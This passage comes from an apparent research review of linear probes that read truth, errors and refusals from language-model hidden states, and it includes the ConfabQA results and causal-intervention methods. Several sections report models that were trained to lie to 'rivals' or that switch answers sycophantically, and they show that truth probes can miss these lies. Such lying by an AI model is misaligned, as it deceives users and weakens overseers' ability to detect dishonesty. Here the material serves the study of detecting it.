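More complex designs may also be worthwhile for generated answers. Mrykhin and Malykh inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input, usually before the question, and trained them together with the probe. This beat the plain linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was on trivia questions with the 32-billion-weight model, where the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868. Some of the gain may be due to a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted the linear probe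 with default regularisation, and Lee and colleagues got better results with a much stronger penalty.

### Checking what the probe has picked up

A probe's high score on held-out answers shows that something in the hidden states correlates with the labels. That something might not be truth, so researchers use control experiments to rule out other explanations.

A probe may succeed because it is powerful enough to learn almost any labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test for this in research on grammar. They gave each word a random label, such as a made-up part of speech, and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising them. If it did nearly as well on them as on real parts of speech, its success on the real task was weak evidence of what the hidden states represent.

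Lee and colleagues ran a related check by training their probes on random labels, and got an AUROC of 0.500. This test is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's, where the random labels recurred in the test data and a probe could score well by memorising them. When each answer gets its own random label, nothing in the training data helps predict the test labels, so any probe should score 0.5 unless the two sets overlap. The check mainly rules out such overlap.

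Another explanation is that true and false answers differ in some superficial way, such as length. A classifier using only the number of words in the answer had AUROCs of 0.546, 0.610 and 0.511 on Lee and colleagues' three datasets, and adjusting for length changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003. Length is therefore not the explanation, but other superficial features might be. On HaluEval, a dataset in which a language model wrote the false answers, Aiersilan got AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941 using only a measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention over earlier tokens in the first layer. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the evidence when the evidence supports the answer. But the first layer does very little processing, so the measure could easily reflect style instead, and a longer answer would also spread attention more widely.

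The main concern with generated answers is that a probe could predict errors by recognising hard questions, since models get these wrong more often and the hidden state reflects the question. A classifier given only the question's text, called a prompt-feature baseline, could do the same, and it can account for most of a probe's apparent success on generated answers. The probe's lead over this baseline measures what the hidden state adds. On written pairs the baseline always scores 0.5, because both answers have the same question.

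### ConfabQA

Kazei built a benchmark called ConfabQA to measure how much hidden states add. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end), 153 are about obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 488 are labelled post-cutoff.

Many tests combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. A model tends to get the first kind right and the second kind wrong, so a probe that only detected whether a question mentions 2025 would appear to detect whether the model knows the answer. The obscure questions add cases from before the cutoff that the model is expected to get wrong, even though the answers were probably in its training data. For example, Rod Steiger won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony,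 but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names a different actor.

Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals. It was right on 62% of the well-known questions, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of the post-cutoff ones. Kazei trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and compared them with four baselines. The first used the words of the question, and the second used simple features of the question, such as its length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area to those features, and the fourth also added the category, a human judgement of how hard the question should be. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the strongest baseline in each row. "Majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

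| What the probe predicts | Majority | Strongest baseline | Probe | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, pre-cutoff only | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, post-cutoff only | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

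The first probe beat majority guessing by 12.4 points, but it beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 points, which is less than the variation between the five parts of the data. That baseline arguably had an unfair advantage because it used a human judgement of difficulty, which isn't part of the question's text. Without that judgement, the probe's lead would be 4.5 points. There may well be a small real signal across all the questions together, but among the obscure questions, where difficulty is roughly constant, the probe did worse than the baseline.

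This result means that anyone who wants to predict Qwen3-1.7B's errors on ConfabQA would do about as well without looking at its hidden states. Those states may still carry information about whether the model will be right, because they probably encode how hard the question is, but the text does too.

The margin also depends on the model and the questions. On ConfabQA as a whole, Llama 3.2 3B's margin was also only 2.4 points, but its probe had little room to do better. Llama got 81% of the pre-cutoff questions right and almost none of the post-cutoff ones, so the baseline was already 91.8% accurate. Kazei ran the same comparison on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two large sets of factual questions. Llama's margins there were 24.9 and 21.3 points, while Qwen3-1.7B's were 4.4 and 9.6 points.

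Llama also refuses far more often than Qwen, declining 63% of the PopQA questions. Refusals count as "not correct", so its probe might have been detecting refusals rather than errors. But when Kazei left the refusals out, margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen3-4B, which is larger than this Llama, had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is Llama's further training, in which Meta taught the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe such a stage. Kazei's explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet trained one model both with and without this stage to test it.

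The benchmark has some problems. An automated check of the 400 unverified post-cutoff answers flagged 22 for a wrong reference answer or a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous. Some questions are near-duplicates and could appear in both the training and the test data. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, although a separate grader with web search agreed with 87% of its labels. With that grader's labels, the probes still beat the baseline that used the words of the question. The models are also small by current standards.

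### What the refusal probe detects

The refusal margins in the table are more convincing than the correctness margins. All 147 refusals were on post-cutoff questions, so a probe could partly succeed by detecting recent dates. But the margin was largest among post-cutoff questions alone, where dates help much less. On Gemma 2 2B, the margin for telling refusals from wrong answers was 16.3 points. Llama's margin was 2.2 points on ConfabQA, too small to count, but 18.4 on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA, where the probe had to tell refusals from all other answers.

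Kazei then investigated what the probe had found in Qwen3-1.7B, partly by applying the model's final step, which scores every token, to the probe's direction w. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of the word "as", some of them in Chinese. Nearly all of this model's refusals begin with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe had learned to detect that the model was about to write "As", rather than an internal signal that it lacked the answer.

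Steering supports this reading. Steering is an intervention that adds a chosen direction to a hidden state. Kazei added the refusal direction once, at the last token of the prompt, for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was about 0.9 times as long as a typical hidden state, 97% of the new answers opened like a refusal, compared with 10% before. Only 30% of the answers were actually refusals. In the rest, the model opened like a refusal and then gave an answer anyway. Asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, for example, it had originally named Luis Llosa. After steering, it began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez. (The director is Jacques Audiard.)

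Kazei got a similar result by forcing the model to start with "As" without changing its hidden states. The model refused 37% of the questions, which is not meaningfully different from 30% with only 30 questions. The direction apparently controls the first word, and the model then continues as it normally would. Random directions of the same length produced refusals on at most 13% of the questions.

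Steering in the opposite direction made the model attempt questions that it had refused. With a strong push, it answered 77% of them wrongly, so the refusals hadn't been hiding knowledge that the model could have used. It still correctly answered 93% of the questions that it had originally got right. Kazei also steered along the direction from the correctness probe. At the strongest setting, 17% of the wrong answers became correct whether the push was towards "correct" or away from it, as one would expect if any large disturbance occasionally changes an answer that the model had barely favoured over another.

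Gemma was easier to steer. A push about six times as long as its typical hidden state turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals, while pushes no longer than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% into refusals. Llama refused nearly every post-cutoff question it couldn't answer, leaving only 12 wrong answers to steer, too few for a clear result.

Directions other than a probe's can also produce refusals. Kazei found a direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that represents the opening word "as". It lies at 81 degrees to the main refusal probe's direction, so the two overlap very little. Adding it still made a refusal opening the most likely start for all 30 wrong answers, and about the same share became real refusals. A search through all 32,768 directions in the dictionary found none that marked wrong answers. The strongest candidates marked topics, such as awards, or ways of phrasing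 a question. However, the dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so a marker for wrong answers could exist in the other half.

### Labels that always coincide

ConfabQA's obscure questions separate two labels that coincide in many other tests, "correct" and "before the cutoff". When two labels agree on every training example, it is impossible to tell which one the probe has learned to detect, and more data of the same kind won't help.

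Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on conversations with allies, using the true value as the label. In these conversations, the true value is always the answer the model should give. A second researcher who wanted a probe for "the answer the model should give" would use the same hidden states and labels, and would get the same w and b.

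The difference shows up only in conversations with rivals, where the two labels are opposites. If the probe's AUROC for the true value is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer has to be 1 − a. Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned, through rewards, to give rivals false answers every time. The probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value at the last layer. It would be natural to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states. The true value had been there all along, perhaps only as a copy of the number in the prompt. (The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the separation of the labels may not explain the whole improvement.)

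The same problem affects ordinary truth probes. A probe trained only on statements like the earlier one about Paris could be tracking truth, popular belief or likelihood in text. In HaluEval, a language model wrote the false answers, so the label "false" may also coincide with that model's writing style. Using a different layer or a stronger penalty might change which of these properties the probe tracks, but the researcher can't tell which one it is from the training score. That requires examples in which the properties don't coincide, such as true and false answers by the same writer.

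## Whether a truth probe still works on new kinds of statement

A probe that tracks truth should keep working when the topic, wording or logical form of a statement changes. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on simple statements, such as ones that place a city in a country, and found a truth direction that often worked on other topics and sentence structures too. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes did little better than guessing on negated statements. Later researchers have tested many other changes, and they disagree about whether a failure means that the model has no general representation of truth or only that the probe missed it.

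### Negated statements

Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple account of why probes fail on negation. In simplified form, they describe a statement's hidden state as

h = μ + τg + τsp

Here μ is an average state, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and p is a polarity direction, along which true and false statements swap places when the sentence contains "not".

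Among affirmative statements, the average true state differs from the average false state by 2(g + p), so a probe trained on them points roughly along g + p. Among negated statements the difference is 2(g − p). How well the probe separates negated statements depends on the product of the two directions:

(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If g is longer than p, the probe also works on negated statements. If g and p are the same length, it does no better than chance on them, and if p is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones.

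In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this whole range within one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe at each of its 32 layers on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probe was almost perfect on affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers it worked on both kinds. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so their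 results may reflect an intermediate stage of the model's computation.

The choice of layer may also partly explain a result in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same facts, using eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in the two Llama-2-7B models. They succeeded on four topics in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction. The trend is clear, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as a success. They also probed each model at only one layer. For the Llama-3.1-8B models this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally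 strong, so probes at a later layer might have done better.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that negation did not harm probe performance, but they trained a new probe on the negated statements. Under Bürger's account, such a probe would find g − p and do very well. The result therefore shows that the model separates true negated statements from false ones, but not that it uses the same direction as for affirmative statements. Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the trained probe, while Bao and colleagues attribute them to the model. Both could be partly right, since the hidden states may contain a general direction that a probe can't find from affirmative statements alone. Training on an equal mix of affirmative and negated statements should reveal it, because the polarity parts cancel and leave g.

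### Harder statements and different prompts

Probes trained on single facts also work on some more complex material. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues' probes beat chance on pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics. The probes also worked on multiple-choice and trivia questions. Incorrect worked examples in the multiple-choice prompts barely changed the scores.

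Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's own trivia answers, of which 55% were right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. A direction learned from plain statements evidently helps distinguish right generated answers from wrong ones, but this filter still accepted most of the wrong ones.

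Poulis and colleagues looked for where transfer fails. Their probe for simple city facts did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Training on a two-city version didn't help. The resulting probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. A model can judge the two-city version by checking two facts separately, without counting, which may be why that version behaved like the easier tasks. Transfer was also poor in arithmetic, where a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

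A probe may also score low on a hard statement because the model hasn't worked out the answer by the last token, so its hidden states there contain no truth value to find. The score of 0.82 makes this unlikely for the five-city lists. It is more plausible for the three-operation equations, because under one prompt even a probe trained on them scored only 0.59. Comparing the probes with the models' own answers would have helped to settle this, but Poulis and colleagues didn't do so. Their harder statements were also longer.

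A probe trained on single-operation equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", transferred surprisingly well to three kinds of statement about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. It seems unlikely that a direction specific to arithmetic could do this, but one that tracks likelihood in text might, since correct sums and correct city facts are probably both more common than incorrect ones.

A probe's accuracy can also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for city facts became almost perpendicular to the originals, and the original probes did much worse at some layers. But differently worded questions all gave similar directions, and probes trained on arithmetic worked better on city facts when the prompt included a question. These results come from four models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and larger models may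 behave differently.

### Unfamiliar wording

Haller and colleagues changed the wording of statements while trying to preserve the facts. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested a new probe for each version, so they were measuring whether true and false statements remained separable at all. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the statements were. To check this measure, they used models whose training text is public and found that statements with higher perplexity contained phrases that were rarer in that text.

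One study trained over 2,000 probes on ten models. On simple statements in their original wording, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96, but the scores fell as the wording became less familiar to the model. The same happened on three harder datasets, and even when the test included only questions that the model answered correctly. Translating the statements lowered scores more than its effect on perplexity would suggest.

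This is a more serious failure than poor transfer, because retraining the probe doesn't fix it. But some of the lost separation may have little to do with truth. A typo in a name can hide which fact the sentence is about, and an automatic translation can turn a true sentence into a false one without changing its label. The rate of decline is also uncertain, because Haller and colleagues give a slope of −1.76 in one passage and −0.53 in another for the same model, type of probe and dataset.

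More natural changes of wording may affect probes less. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical questions and found that changes in register, such as formality, left the truth direction largely intact. Negation and questions from a different collection still caused probe failures.

### Changing what counts as true

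Researchers also disagree about how to label some statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) treats claims from fiction as neither true nor false, along with claims about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

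To test how much this choice matters, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with some of the "neither" statements relabelled as true. In the first version of their paper, which covers sixteen models, relabelling invented statements moved the probe's boundary more than relabelling well-known fiction.

The later version, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 models and counts the true statements that the original probe accepted and the retrained one rejected. These came to less than 2% for city locations, 4% for medicine uses and 8% for word meanings. With effects this small, the difference between fiction and invention was less consistent.

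The models' answers changed much more. Dies and colleagues put 100 invented statements about cities in the prompt and asked whether a real statement was true, false or neither. The median model reversed 51% to 53% of the "true" verdicts it had given without those statements. With fictional statements, it reversed 17% to 27%.

The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because relabelling changes the probe but not the hidden states, while a new prompt changes the hidden states. The real facts also kept the label "true" in every round of training, which would keep the probe's boundary in place. The small percentages are good evidence that the models separate real facts from made-up ones, but a probe could still fail when the prompt is misleading.

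### Lies and sycophancy

Ying and colleagues tested the widest range of statements, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The statements covered five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but their AUROC fell to about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

One of these was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note in which the user claimed to be an expert and gave an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. For the other kind, they told the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person" and paired this prompt with true and false statements. Since the user expected falsehoods, they labelled the true statements as lies.

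Neither test measures literal truth. In the dishonest-person test, a probe that tracked truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, for the same reason that a probe trained on allies scored near 0 on rivals in Jayabahu's game, while one that tracked the user's expectations would score 1. The score of 0.55 fits neither, so the prompt seems to have disrupted whatever the probe was detecting. In the sycophancy test, the label depends on whether the answer changed, not on whether it was correct. The expert's opinion may also have changed which answer the hidden states marked as true, in which case a truth probe would be correct not to flag a lie.

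Further training seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. In the chat versions, their AUROC was 0.59 and 0.62.

Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all their datasets, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of statement often fails to find it.

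A joint probe can work on both kinds of statement even if the model represents them in unrelated ways. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, true city statements could lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while honest answers to an expert lay at (0, 1) and sycophantic ones at (0, −1). These two differences are perpendicular, yet the direction (1, 1) gives every true or honest example a score of 1 and every false or sycophantic one a score of −1. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, which leaves plenty of room for such combinations. Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new examples of the kinds it was trained on, so their result can't rule this out.

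The paper mentions this possibility to explain its results from steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along directions specific to one dataset slightly increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones on average, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were too small to settle the matter.

### Hallucination detectors on new data

A detector may face several of these changes at once. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined detectors for answers that should rely on a supplied source in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They focused on ReDeEP, a leading method that measures how much a model attends to the source and how much the knowledge stored in its parameters alters the hidden states.

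Researchers had tested ReDeEP on RAGTruth, a dataset of model outputs in which people have marked the hallucinations. RAGTruth combines three tasks, and Llama-2-7B hallucinates far more often on one of them, turning structured data into text. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every data-to-text output and nothing else. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-2-7B. The rule scores 0.5 within any single task because it treats every output in that task alike.

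| Task | Outputs with hallucinations | Fixed rule | ReDeEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 86% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | – | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

ReDeEP's overall score is barely better than the fixed rule's, and it is higher than ReDeEP's score on any single task. Most of the overall score could therefore come from recognising the task. The task is easy to recognise from hidden states, since a linear probe could identify data-to-text prompts perfectly. The fixed rule is a very crude prompt-feature baseline, and this comparison has the same problem that ConfabQA exposed with hard questions.

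The linear probes found some signal within each task, but it didn't transfer. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe on all of RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, its AUROC was 0.51. ReDeEP scored 0.52. Other layers might have transferred better, because the researchers used the ones that had done best on the three tasks together, which favours layers that are good at recognising the task. Their conclusion also doesn't hold for every detector, since some trained on long answers do transfer, as a later section describes.

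Unrealistic training statements are another reason for poor transfer. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got almost the same results. The best probes for Llama-2-7B averaged 83% accuracy on topics left out of training. But the false statements included some that a model would be unlikely to write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

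On 245 statements generated by the older model OPT-6.7B, the probes were at most 64% accurate with the usual cutoff. For OPT, layer 20 did best on the template statements, but the last layers did best on the generated ones. A researcher who used templates to choose a layer would therefore choose a poor one for the model's own text.

Servedio and colleagues also built two harder datasets. For the first, they filled each template with every wrong value available, such as every wrong country for a city, and favoured the false sentences to which the model gave the highest probability. They dropped a fact if its true sentence wasn't among the more probable ones, because the model probably hadn't learned it. These choices make it harder for a probe to succeed by tracking how likely a text is. For the second, they collected the model's own answers to questions. They report that the earlier findings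 held up only partly and that transfer to generated statements remained difficult. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' mean shift worked on written pairs but not on generated answers.

### One truth direction or many

These results could mean that models have no general representation of truth, only separate features that mark correct statements about cities, correct sums and so on. Ying and colleagues favour another explanation, in which a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones, and a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of the two.

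Nearly right angles between truth directions from different tasks are weak evidence for the first reading, though its supporters have often cited them. Two probes can point in very different directions and still rank statements almost identically. Suppose the first number in a hidden state has a variance of 100 and the second, which varies independently, has a variance of 0.01. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 10) are 84 degrees apart, but the correlation between their scores is 0.995 because the second number hardly varies.

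Ying and colleagues use a measure that takes this into account, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found the same linear relationship in all eight conditions it tested.

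The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is accurate on those data, any probe whose scores closely follow its scores must be accurate too. Using the measure to predict transfer to a new kind of statement also requires labeled statements of that kind, since one of the two probes has to be trained on them.

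A better test would leave whole kinds of statement out of training. Suppose the difference between the model's representations of true and false statements of kind k is g + l_k, where g is shared across kinds and l_k is specific to that kind. A probe trained on many kinds points roughly along g plus the average of the specific parts. If those parts are unrelated, they increasingly cancel as the researcher adds more kinds, leaving mostly g, and the probe should get better at classifying new kinds of statement. If there is no shared part, its AUROC on new kinds should stay near 0.5 however many kinds it has trained on.

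Liu and colleagues (2024) came close to running this test. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new data, while training on more than 40 datasets gave reliable transfer to other tasks. This result and the transfer among Ying's five kinds of truth make it more likely that models have some general direction. But the direction might still track likelihood in text or popular belief. To rule these out, the researcher should also test the probe on statements left out of training for which truth, likelihood and belief differ, like the earlier examples about the Great Wall and Bordeaux. The researcher should also check that a probe trained on the new kind of statement can separate true from false. If it can't, as with some of the three-operation equations, a failure to transfer doesn't help show which reading is right.

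## Testing by intervention whether the model uses what it encodes

A probe can read whether a statement is true from a model's hidden states even if the model never uses that information. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an imaginary language model, made by adding one neuron to an ordinary model. The neuron is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no connection to any later layer. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, yet the enlarged model would give the same output as the original on every input.

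Nobody adds neurons like this to real models, but a hidden state can still carry information the model doesn't use. The information may be left over from an earlier calculation, or be useful only for other tasks. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers can remove a direction from the hidden state, add one, or copy a state from one run into another. When they remove a direction, they can predict only that some ability will get worse. When they add one, they can predict which way the output will move, and when they copy a state, they can sometimes predict the exact answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) fits all three methods into a single mathematical framework.

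### Removing a direction

Ablation removes the part of a hidden state that lies along a chosen direction. If u is a direction of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · u)u

so every state now scores zero along u. Some researchers use the average score instead, since zero may be an unusual value. The model then finishes its calculation from h′.

Suppose a researcher removes a truth direction, and the model can no longer tell true statements from false ones but writes as grammatically as before. If removing random directions has no such effect, the model was probably using information encoded along the truth direction. That information might not be about truth, because removing the direction also removes anything else encoded along it, such as whether a statement is widely believed.

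An intervention that changes little or nothing is harder to interpret. Sutter and colleagues found two dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states that let them control whether the model carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. The model normally got 99.1% of these sums right, and 98.8% with both dimensions removed. When they removed random pairs of dimensions instead, its accuracy was 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The model can therefore add almost as well without the two dimensions, though removing them did slightly more harm than removing a typical random pair. The model may still normally use them, with later layers compensating for the loss, as other researchers have seen later layers do.

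### Adding a direction

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α is the strength of the push. If a push towards "false" makes the model reject statements it had accepted, the direction can control the answer, but the model may not normally use it. Sutter and colleagues describe directions that make a plural verb more likely even though sentences with singular and plural subjects don't differ along them. To show that the model normally uses a direction, a researcher would also have to check that natural inputs differ along it in the way the explanation requires.

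The output also has to change in the right way. Many of Kazei's steered answers, for instance, opened like refusals but weren't refusals. A failed push means little, since it may have been too weak or at the wrong layer. (A later section covers failed attempts to correct false answers by steering.)

### Copying a state

Activation patching copies a whole hidden state from one run into another, as in the earlier swap between the questions about Chopin and Conrad. If copying the state at "Chopin" into the Conrad run makes the model give Chopin's birthplace, that state contains enough information to determine the answer, and later layers use it.

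However, a changed answer can't show that the state copied from "Chopin" already contained the birthplace. That state also carries his name, his profession and much else, and the model may have looked up the birthplace in a later layer using only the name. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information may be at another token, perhaps because the model had already copied it there.

To test for one property, the researcher has to copy only the part of the state that is supposed to hold it. They also need to know what the model should answer if they have found the right part.

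### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

Causal abstraction supplies this prediction. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, including its intermediate steps, and then checks whether changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have the same effect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, express the requirement as

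τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

Here Nᵢ(x) is everything the network computes on input x after an intervention i, A is the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's terms. The translation depends on an alignment, which specifies which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's variables. The alignment has to be explicit because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

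Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. The researcher runs the network on a base input of (1, 2, 3), for which S is 3 and the output is 6, and on a source input of (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9 and the output is 15. In an interchange intervention, the researcher then runs the base input again, but replaces the part of the hidden state that is thought to hold S with the same part from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

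An output of 12 would rule out some explanations, but not all. The table shows the expected output for each thing the copied part might contain, first with this source and then with another. The base is (1, 2, 3) throughout.

| What the copied part holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
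| The final answer | 15 | 19 |

With the source (4, 5, 6), a network that first added b and c would also output 12. With the source (4, 6, 9), the candidate networks would give different outputs. A researcher would normally use many different pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If 870 out of 1,000 swaps match, the IIA is 87%. This score should be compared with the score expected by chance. If a, b and c are random digits from 0 to 9, the base and the source sometimes have the same S, so a swap that did nothing would still match about 6.7% of the time. For a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives 50%. The score also depends on the network's ordinary accuracy. If the network gets only 88% of sums right, an IIA of 87% is close to the most one could expect.

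The 130 mismatches may also be informative. If most involved large sums, for example, the network might be using a different method for those.

### Learning where a variable is stored

A variable is unlikely to occupy its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden neurons are

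h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). If h₁ held the first input, copying it from the source should change the output to "true". But h₁ is 0.60 in the source run and h₂ is 0.94 in the base run, which add up to only 1.54, so the output stays "false".

The network does keep its inputs separate, but along directions rotated 20 degrees from the neuron axes. Undoing this rotation makes the first coordinate exactly x₁ and the second exactly x₂. Swapping the first coordinate and then reapplying the rotation now gives the predicted output.

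Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for a real network. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions that S should occupy, and starts with a random rotation R. Each interchange intervention then produces the state

h′ = R⁻¹(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base)

where P keeps the dimensions assigned to S and I − P keeps the rest. The network finishes its calculation from h′, and training adjusts R to make the algorithm's predicted output more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

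Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. It should answer "true" to (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" to (A, B, C, C). The hypothesised algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. At the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons that a search found. At the third layer, DAS's IIA was close to the chance level of 50%. These scores are for the data used to learn the rotation, so they are less impressive than the same scores on new inputs would be.

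A part of the model's state can also reach an IIA of 100% when it holds only the inputs to a result, not the result itself. In the addition example, a part that held 4 and 5 separately would pass the same test as one that held only their sum, 9. Geiger and colleagues found a case like this in BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "in a car" follows from "in a taxi". DAS located a variable for whether one word implies the other, again with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split this part of the state into two parts that each identified one of the words. BERT was apparently storing the two words separately, not the relation between them. The equality variable in the small network didn't split like this.

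### The non-linear representation dilemma

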